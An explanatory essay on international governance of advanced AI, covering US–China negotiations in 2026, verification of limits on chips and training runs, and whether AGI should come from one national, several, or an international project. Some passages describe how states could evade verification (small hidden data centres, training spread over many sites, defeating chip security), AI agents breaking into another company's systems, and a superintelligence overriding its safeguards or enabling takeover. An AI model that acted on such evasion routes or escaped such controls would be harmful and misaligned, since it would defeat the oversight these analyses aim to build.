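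Other critics add that China's leaders and its people have different interests. The few officials who would have to approve a deal might not want one that made ordinary citizens much richer but spread power widely. The paper answers that those officials would be in greater danger if they lost a race to an American superintelligence. This gives them a reason to want some deal, though perhaps one with less openness than Plan A.

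Smuggled chips could prevent an agreement even between willing governments. American export controls have pushed part of China's chip trade underground, so the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. It might then be unable to prove that it had no secret project, even if it had none. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

The writer Dave Friedman argues more broadly in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. According to Friedman, individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, a little lower than the range Kokotajlo gives, and their analysis suggests a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Combining these figures gives a deal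 about a 2 to 8 percent chance of happening and then lasting a decade without serious damage.

Kokotajlo replies that political limits can shift quickly in a crisis. The Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation, yet in June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering its most advanced models. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of Germany invading the Soviet Union, and their officials worked together daily even though Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. His team has run about a hundred war games, in which the United States and China have often agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually too late to help. War games are weak evidence about how real governments would act, and a wartime alliance against a visible enemy is easier to form than one against a risk that many people doubt. Still, even a small chance that leaders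 will suddenly want a deal is a good reason to draft one in advance.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questions whether a deal should come first. He argues that waiting for China means conceding that America cannot regulate its own companies unless others do the same, when much of the American public already wants regulation. Kokotajlo mostly agrees and says he would now start at home. For example, the government could require AI companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, instead of roughly half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, and he expects it to slow China too, because Chinese companies copy many American methods. Starting at home also has the advantage of not requiring a foreign government's trust for the first step.

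### How a deal would settle disputes

In 2031 in the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because safety tests before release would no longer show what a system might become. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other, and China's leader finally agrees to a ban if America accepts the same one.

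The LessWrong essay objects that this is hardly a procedure. Countries usually sign agreements so that they can settle disputes by rules, as members of the World Trade Organization were meant to, rather than by strength. A voting system would be hard to design, because two members can tie and neither country would want to give others the deciding vote. In the meantime, each would hold a switch that could wreck much of the other's economy. One government might use it for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips. Experts would also disagree about whether a new training method was dangerous, whereas radar during the Cold War could at least show whether missiles were in the air.

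The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better system. The author thought open research and the threat of destroying chips would improve on the present situation even if countries had to improvise a response to each dispute. That may be right once a deal exists, but governments are unlikely to give a rival the power to destroy their chips without knowing what steps would come before its use. A treaty would probably need milder penalties, such as closing a single data centre for a month, and a panel that could order them quickly.

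Privacy is another obstacle to agreement. Since almost everything in the story's economy runs on AI, a government that can inspect AI use can inspect almost everything. According to the essay, the deal would let at most a hundred thousand of a planned hundred billion chips (measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents), or one in a million, serve customers with the firmest promise to keep no records. The author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would probably be worse if one government or a few companies controlled AI. Even if both points are correct, the two governments could still quietly drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the deal.

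### Stricter plans and faster ones

Some critics think Plan A allows too much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would delay superintelligence indefinitely, until people can build it safely. Other critics would dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, so that restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years. Factories are easier to monitor than algorithms, and the delay would make a broken agreement much less dangerous.

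The AI Futures Project accepts that a stricter halt might turn out better than its own Plan A, but its main worry is secret projects. If the rest of the world had little computing power and no advanced AI, even a modest hidden project could give its owner a great advantage. Under Plan A, the same project would lag behind AI that everyone could use. Supporters of dismantling reply that two governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories probably wouldn't run secret projects. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how afraid leaders would have to be before they signed any agreement.

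Others oppose any slowdown. Alexander answers them by pointing out how fast the "slow" world would be. In the story, critics of regulation who hope for a cure for cancer by 2050 would get one by 2035, and the economy would grow faster than most of them forecast. This argument works well against people who expect steady, moderate gains from AI, but less well against someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it will probably be safe, because that person would blame the deal for every cancer death during the delay.

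### What leaders have put their names to

Diplomacy in 2026 has produced one notable joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president published on 21 September. It carried the names of 22 leaders and ministers from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China and Britain were not on the list, which remained open to others.

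The Call asks companies to test models before release and to let independent evaluators examine them. It asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

That last request comes closest to what an agreement on intelligence explosions would need, since somebody has to call governments together before the explosion is over. But the signatories promised only to support exploring it, and the Call contains no limit on AI development. Countries with few frontier developers also give up little by signing. Their support could still matter later, because one of them, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

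### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese and US officials discussed AI alongside trade in the days before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Each government then published its own list of results. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold its next exchange in November, and to create a direct channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

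The American list contains the same AI commitments but calls all AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both versions. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that the two countries had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters because some people want to limit superintelligence in the narrower sense, and a treaty that did so would need a word for it that means the same thing to both countries.

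The incident channel could be useful soon. If AI agents from a company in one country broke into computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Plan A would also require each side to see the other's research before anything went wrong, since research can speed up without causing an incident.

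It is also unclear how far the dialogue has got. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that it had been launched (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but on 17 November EconoTimes described the talks as still to come. Unofficial talks began earlier, and Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. These can help experts agree on terms and ideas, but they do not bind either government.

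Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which is the most specific result of the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, a much narrower promise. The agreement extends an understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

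BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but doesn't explain what they are. It also reports that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Until one of the governments publishes the guardrails, the agreement is best treated as a reported statement of good intentions. Even the military promise covers a different danger from the one Plan A addresses, because requiring a human to approve attacks does not slow AI research.

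The United States and China have continued to compete over chips. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Plan A would require the two governments to declare where their chips are and jointly manage the supply of new ones.

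### The dispute over global rules

Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Two months earlier in Washington, Xi had said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

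China's position sounds closer to Plan A, but a call for human control commits a government to nothing until someone defines it and checks it. A country that is behind also has a reason to ask the leading country for restraint. The American and Chinese governments have long disagreed over who should make the rules. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes disagreements over the role of the United Nations and over which values the rules should reflect. The United States resists global rules but could still accept a deal between two countries, which is how Plan A begins. Trump has accepted a dialogue with China that he might refuse to hold at the UN.

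Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and proposed a "Manchester Compact" in which countries would agree that humans must always keep control. His office said the Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham named the danger of an intelligence explosion more directly than the leaders at Shenzhen did. But the Compact is still a proposal, and an agreement on principles would not by itself limit AI capabilities.

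Britain plans to pursue the Compact when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Unlike the list of leaders behind the September Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it normally works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text.

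## Checking that a limit on AI development is kept

A government that accepts a real limit on AI gives up a possible advantage, so it will want evidence that its rivals are keeping to the limit too. Most proposals for getting this evidence focus on compute, the chips that train and run AI systems.

### Why chips are the usual target

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, people can change what they work on without anyone noticing, and electricity has many other uses. Chips are easier to control because inspectors can count them. Frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and a single Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison, cost about $30,000 in 2025. Few companies can make such chips. TSMC of Taiwan has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and two or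 three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory that AI chips need. This concentration may not last, because China is building its own supply chain.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stay separate from the rest of the economy. This expectation was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because frontier developers automate their research with the same kinds of models and chips that serve their customers. Finding a large data centre would therefore not show what it was being used for.

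### From the chip factory to the training run

Inspectors could follow a chip through four stages, learning more at each one but also seeing more of the other side's secrets.

Inspectors at a chip factory could count the finished chips and record who bought each one. The manufacturer would have to reveal its output and its customers.

Inspectors could follow AI chips to a data centre and return at random times to check that they were still there. The owner would have to disclose the address, which an enemy could use to plan an attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

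Power meters and taps on the cables between chips can help show what a data centre is doing. With 2025 methods, training moves far more data between chips than answering customers' questions does. Inspectors could also install slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. Monitoring would expose the operator's pattern of business and possibly some of its customers' data.

To check a particular training run, inspectors would need the company's code, its training data and copies of the model from different points in the run. They could pick a few stretches at random, repeat them on chips they trust and see whether they got roughly the same result. Handing over this material would put the company's most valuable secrets at risk.

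Baker and colleagues therefore suggest running such checks on a sealed group of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply the chips so that it could trust the result, and the inspected side would control all output, which might be a single yes or no. Some recent chips have a feature with the same aim, called Confidential Computing, which lets a program examine secret data and release only an agreed result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic.

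A weak check at one stage can undo strong checks at the others. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre, and inspectors would have only a 30 percent chance of catching it. Violations are much harder to hide when inspectors use several independent methods to look for them. If three methods each had an even chance of finding a hidden site, all three would miss it only one time in eight.

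### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out in full what a strict limit might look like. It sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
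| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing, and only listed methods are allowed | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Over two years |

MIRI set the ban's threshold low because it wanted a margin for better algorithms and because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. For comparison, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

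MIRI's draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. MIRI chose this number because 16 H100s would need two years to reach the amount of computation at which training is banned, and because very few individuals own that many. But the limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 operations, and 16 H100s could reach it in about ten weeks without being inspected.

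The draft would also restrict research that would make general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, help people train them outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Applied work, for example on medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country would have to punish violations within its borders.

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. If it approved the inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. For violations, the council could demand more monitoring, make a country surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

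The council acts only if both members agree, which is a serious flaw. If American intelligence found a suspicious building in China, China could veto the inspection and then veto any finding that it had broken the rules. MIRI modelled its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. A refusal would at least be a warning, and the draft allows a country with credible evidence to take protective action alone. Enforcement between the two superpowers would then rest on much the same threat of sabotage as MAIM.

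### What is ready and what needs years of work

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect every kind of violation.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed record of the code and data each chip used | Skilled attackers can probably defeat those in today's chips |
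| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Unsolved problems in the analysis, and wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | A small or loyal staff |
| Interviews with employees | Violations that show up in inconsistent answers | People who lie well |
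| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Evidence that other countries cannot easily check |

The three layers that depend on people could start soon, because they need little new technology. Determined states could probably get round the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security module with a high security rating. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost around $120 billion.

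MIRI's draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand secret cheating by a state. Adding them to existing chips might take another year or two. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could speed up tenfold in seventeen months. If it did, a government that began this work at the start of an intelligence explosion would finish too late.

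Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that giving inspectors physical access to data centres can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet. MIRI's draft agreement relies on this, and would have operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. An agreement could therefore start before the technology was ready, but it would be more intrusive and leave more chips idle.

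Baker and colleagues also had much looser limits in mind than MIRI's. Their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, 3,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 20 times the draft's limit of 10^24. Small errors matter far more under the lower limit. If power readings could be wrong by 5 percent, the operator of 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them and reach 10^24 operations in less than two and a half days.

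### How better software loosens a fixed limit

Better software gets a more capable model out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold weakens as research advances. MIRI's draft uses a 2024 estimate, probably now out of date, that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Chan and colleagues' calculation uses a current pace of one doubling every four and a half months, or about sixfold a year. At ten times that pace, a sixfold gain would take about five weeks.

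Under the draft, a run below 10^22 operations needs no approval. The next table shows how long it would be before such a run could match one that needs 10^24 operations today.

| Improvement in software | Time until 10^22 operations do the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year | About 4 years |
| Sixfold a year | About 2 and a half years |
| Ten times the sixfold pace | About 3 months |

After that, anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could spend a week training a model of the kind the agreement was meant to prevent.

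Officials could keep lowering the limits. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of its technical body change them immediately for 30 days, unless a council member objects. But at ten times the current pace, a new threshold would be more than four times too high by the end of that period. The 16-chip rule would have to fall to two or three chips after five weeks and to less than one chip after ten weeks, when it would begin to cover powerful home computers.

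These figures assume that improvements discovered in large data centres work just as well in small training runs, which may not be true. They also assume that research continues at full speed, so they are mainly an argument against limiting only training runs. A company could go through an intelligence explosion without any training run above 10^22 operations. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, half the chips could complete more than 400 runs a day just below that size while the other half ran the AI researchers who planned them.

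This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. Baker and colleagues are less ambitious, and doubt that verification can keep AI below a particular level of capability indefinitely. They see its purpose as giving governments time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread.

### Hidden sites, existing chips and scattered training

Inspectors would probably find a very large secret data centre. In a site with 100,000 H100s, the chips alone draw 70 megawatts, which requires heavy power lines that satellites can see. A government could disguise the site as an aluminium smelter, but inspectors could visit every smelter. Building it underwater would require one of the few companies with experience, and an employee there might reveal the project.

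Smaller sites are a much bigger problem because nobody has a reliable way to find them. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, is unsure about 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach the banned training level of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and one with 100 could reach it in four months. One such violation would hardly be a disaster, because the ban is set below the level of models that already existed in 2025, but that safety margin shrinks whenever software improves.

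Chips that companies have already sold are hard to track for a similar reason. MIRI proposes tracing them through sales records, interviews and payments to owners who hand them over, starting with the largest clusters. Its timetable covers groups of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and more than 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest, although the text of the agreement gives countries only 120 days to register them all. Sales records are little help in finding smuggled chips, and MIRI estimates that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. If 1 percent of the lower number stayed hidden, a secret project would have the 1,000 chips it needs.

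A developer might also spread one training run over many places. A hundred offices with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million. The draft would treat them as one cluster if they worked on the same task, but that definition wouldn't help inspectors find them. Baker and colleagues answer that inspectors could still track chips from the factory, and that running so many sites would involve many people who might report the project. This answer is good for new AI chips but weaker for chips sold before tracking began. If thousands of consumer machines could do the training, only informants and spies could detect it.

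### Research that needs few chips

A few people with ordinary computers can start developing a new algorithm. MIRI responds that few people can advance the frontier. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors would interview such people and keep track of their jobs. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

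That might stop most large projects. It would be far less reliable against a small team with a new idea, since tens of millions of people know the basics of AI. A research ban could also face constitutional challenges in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing what it said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court decided whether blocking publication was legal.

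Automation weakens every verification method that depends on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. If AI did most of the work and only 29 people remained, the chance would be 25 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to refuse work that violates a limit and to report it. A government could undo that training, although the people it asked to do so might report the request.

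Existing AI systems create a harder problem because they can do research without anyone training a new model. MIRI's draft concentrates on training partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing systems were capable enough for their research to matter much. A year later, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. Power readings may be enough to tell training from ordinary use, but someone would have to read a model's output to know whether it was helping a customer or designing a better algorithm.

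An AI auditor could review a data centre's work inside a sealed cluster, and its operators could then wipe its memory. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when AI agents will be reliable enough for this. They also mention a proposal by Ben Harack and others to keep volunteer auditors in physical isolation, since humans would remember what they had seen. For now, no tested method can show that a large data centre is not running automated AI research without giving inspectors deep access to its work.

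### The cost in surveillance

Inspectors who read what AI systems write would also see what people ask them. MIRI accepts that a government could abuse an agreement that concentrates chips in known places, monitors training and keeps track of researchers. But it argues that the alternative is worse, because the first superintelligence might give unrivalled power to ten people or fewer. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt that it is coming would see a definite loss of privacy in return for protection against a speculative danger.

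Good design could make the checks less intrusive. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only large-scale computing, releasing as little information as possible from each check, and requiring several parties to approve any use of a device that can switch off another country's chips. They also advise against developing better lie detectors, which would help with interviews but be easy to abuse.

The promise to leave small users alone can last only as long as the limit on research. If software kept improving, inspectors would have to move from data centres to offices and eventually to home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try. Governments would then have to give up the limit and rely on the defences they had built while it lasted.

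## One project, several rivals or an international venture

Even a well-enforced limit would only delay development. If people eventually built superintelligence, the work could be led by competing companies, as it is now, or by one national project, a coalition of states, or a global body. The choice matters most if whoever succeeds could gain authority over everyone else.

### One authority over the whole world

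Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls that outcome a singleton. A singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule. Even a moral code could form a singleton if enough people followed it, and favoured others who did, to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. A singleton could leave people as free as a liberal state does and enforce only a few background rules.

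Any singleton can solve global coordination problems. Alder and Birch, the two companies that skipped their safety tests, would both have tested if a government had fined each of them 2 for skipping. The fine would have reduced the earnings from skipping from 4 to 2 if the other company tested, and from 1 to −1 if it didn't, so testing would have earned more in both cases. No existing authority can fine a superpower, but a singleton could. Bostrom thinks a singleton could end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and stop a small group from using a decisive technology to impoverish everyone else.

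The power to enforce rules on everyone also makes a bad singleton extremely dangerous. Today a badly governed country falls behind its neighbours, some of its people leave, foreign ideas get in, and other states may intervene. East Germans, for example, could see on West German television how much better people lived there. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to put this kind of pressure on it, and good surveillance could stop opposition from forming inside, so the regime might last forever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but they would exist only as long as the singleton allowed them to.

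In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international organisations. That trend is weak evidence because large political units have also split. United Nations membership rose from 51 in 1945 to 193 as empires broke up. An intelligence explosion would offer a more direct route to a singleton.

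Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a world government could emerge without anybody planning it. Whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, must decide whose instructions the system ultimately obeys. The obvious answer is the project's own board. If an intelligence explosion then quickly turned AGI into superintelligence, the board would control a system that might be able to disarm every army and block every rival project, and giving up that power would be the board's choice.

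Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach this position, because its government starts out far stronger and could take it over. A national project would have no government above it, though foreign governments could threaten war or withhold the parts it needs to make chips. A coalition might be even harder for outsiders to stop, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies. The argument for a coalition therefore depends heavily on its members being able to restrain each other.

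### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development, with some form of government project under way by 2027 or 2028. AI companies and cloud providers might "voluntarily" merge their work in a joint venture rather than be nationalised, and their relationship with the Pentagon could resemble Boeing's. Companies would develop civilian uses later, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

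He begins with the risk of theft, arguing that a company cannot vet its staff as an intelligence agency can, restrict their freedom to leave, or defend a data centre against attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all of the American frontier laboratories.

Aschenbrenner also wants what he calls a sane chain of command. Democracies don't let company chief executives command nuclear weapons, and he sees no reason to let them command something more powerful. The American army could already seize power, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented that for more than two centuries. By contrast, he says, the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. On safety, he doubts that competing companies would agree to give up part of their lead to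 take precautions, or that ordinary regulation could keep up when the situation changed every week. He isn't confident that a government would do well, but he is confident that it would do better than start-ups.

His point about the chain of command has a weakness that he almost identifies. He warns that a chief executive could stage a coup without any employees' help, because machines would be doing most of their work by then. A president could do the same if a government project had made the generals unnecessary.

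*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions the comparison with the atomic bomb. If AI is used in thousands of products, as electricity is, a government can keep its weapons secret without controlling the AI industry. Governments already do this with most military technology. This is a good argument about today's AI, but it would fail if a stolen model could itself carry out the research that leads to superintelligence, because the model itself would then need protecting.

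### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of merging in more detail and finds most of them unclear. Merging would end racing between Western companies, though rival teams might still compete within the merged project. Merging would also end some useful competition, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible.

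Merging American projects could either widen or narrow the country's lead over China. Pooling chips might speed up American work, leaving more time for precautions, but bureaucracy might slow it down. China might also respond with a merger of its own. If merging saved each country six months, the American lead would stay the same and everybody would have six months less to prepare. A government that had justified its project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause halfway.

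Security involves a similar trade-off. Suppose each of three companies has a 20 percent chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its model is 49 percent. A single project would be safer unless the extra attention from foreign spies raised its own risk from 20 percent to 49 percent or more. But Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't provide or require strong security at all three companies.

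Forethought finds that merging projects into one would have a fairly clear effect only on the concentration of power. A merged project would have more resources than any one company, no Western rival able to expose its misconduct, and closer ties to the president. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of society would fall further behind it. Rules could require it to sell access or limit how it uses its money, but government policy is easier to reverse than competitive pressure. Forethought therefore concludes, very tentatively, that merging would probably do more harm than good.

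That conclusion relies partly on the researchers' low estimate, below 10 percent, of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kokotajlo thinks such a catastrophe is far more likely, so he would have much more reason to accept a concentration of power if it gave people more time.

Some people who dislike the idea of a single project support one anyway because they think it is inevitable. Forethought argues that it isn't. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, it says, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for at least two. A government could also stop the leading project from widening its lead, for example by making it sell rivals any model that took a tenth as much effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) as its best one.

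Forethought thinks good design matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then let many companies adapt and sell the resulting models. Alternatively, several companies could stay independent but have to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Either design needs a competent government, so a country that would run a single project badly would probably regulate several badly too.

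### What CERN and Intelsat could teach

States have shared advanced technology before. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and richer members pay more. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI laboratory set up this way would look fair to its members. But if it published everything, outsiders could get its results without stealing them. The members would also have to agree on who could profit from the results, a problem that barely arises in particle physics.

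Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a more commercial example. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was far enough ahead to build one alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, particularly in developing countries. It also didn't want the telephone company AT&T to own a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create a global system with other nations.

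American negotiators started with only the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia. They avoided the United Nations because its members would probably have demanded one vote per country. The founders signed interim terms in August 1964, two years after the law passed, and Intelsat had global coverage by 1969.

Intelsat's members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return they received service, a share of the profits, free technical information, and contracts if their companies could match others on price and quality. Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic, including long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes. The rules capped newcomers' combined votes so that the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent.

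The United States still could not decide everything alone, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, so Europe could not block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

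The Europeans had considered building a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because the interim terms promised a renegotiation. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat.

Weighted voting and a small group of founders could work for AI too, but the promise to renegotiate would be much less reliable. In the 1960s, everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. During an intelligence explosion the lead might grow, and by the time of the talks the United States might need nothing from its partners. America's allies have more to bargain with now than they had in the 1960s, because Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential for advanced chips. But they would lose much of that leverage once the United States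 owned enough chips.

The military kept its satellites separate from Intelsat's, whereas a single AI model could serve both military and commercial users. In a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader doubts that a project with several member states could stop its technology from spreading at all.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a draft treaty for such a project. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and ban frontier training outside the project.

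| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent |
| The other eight founders together | 15 percent |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10 percent |
| Later buyers, including companies (which would get no vote) | 23 percent |

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving allies real influence over a few decisions while leaving daily management to the Americans. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these decisions, but to pass one it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. If every share carried a vote, it would also have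 to raise its 52 percent of the vote to 67 percent, the total held by all nine founders.

Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder's leaders would have a switch to shut down the data centres, and, if the technology allows, each founder would hold part of an encrypted model, which at least two thirds of them would have to unlock together. Countries outside the project would get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty, provided they did not train frontier models.

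These safeguards are the best part of the plan because they would work even against a member that stopped caring about its promises. But they would also have to hold up if a member persuaded or ordered a superintelligence to defeat them. The draft also postpones permanent terms until as late as five years after AGI, when the other founders may have little leverage. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier, though Taiwan makes most of the chips the project would need.

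The United States might join an international venture to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also press it to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines. Such threats sound far-fetched today, and Forethought thinks they would become credible only if governments believed an intelligence explosion was close.

The plan would exclude most of humanity from real power. Forethought defends this partly by arguing that replacing a single ruler with a coalition of democracies multiplies the number of people represented by hundreds of millions, while expanding the coalition to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. This is a strong argument against dictatorship, but it is a poor reason to exclude people because it could justify ignoring nine tenths of humanity on almost any issue. The better, practical argument is that the United States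 would be unlikely to give up as much power as a global democracy would require.

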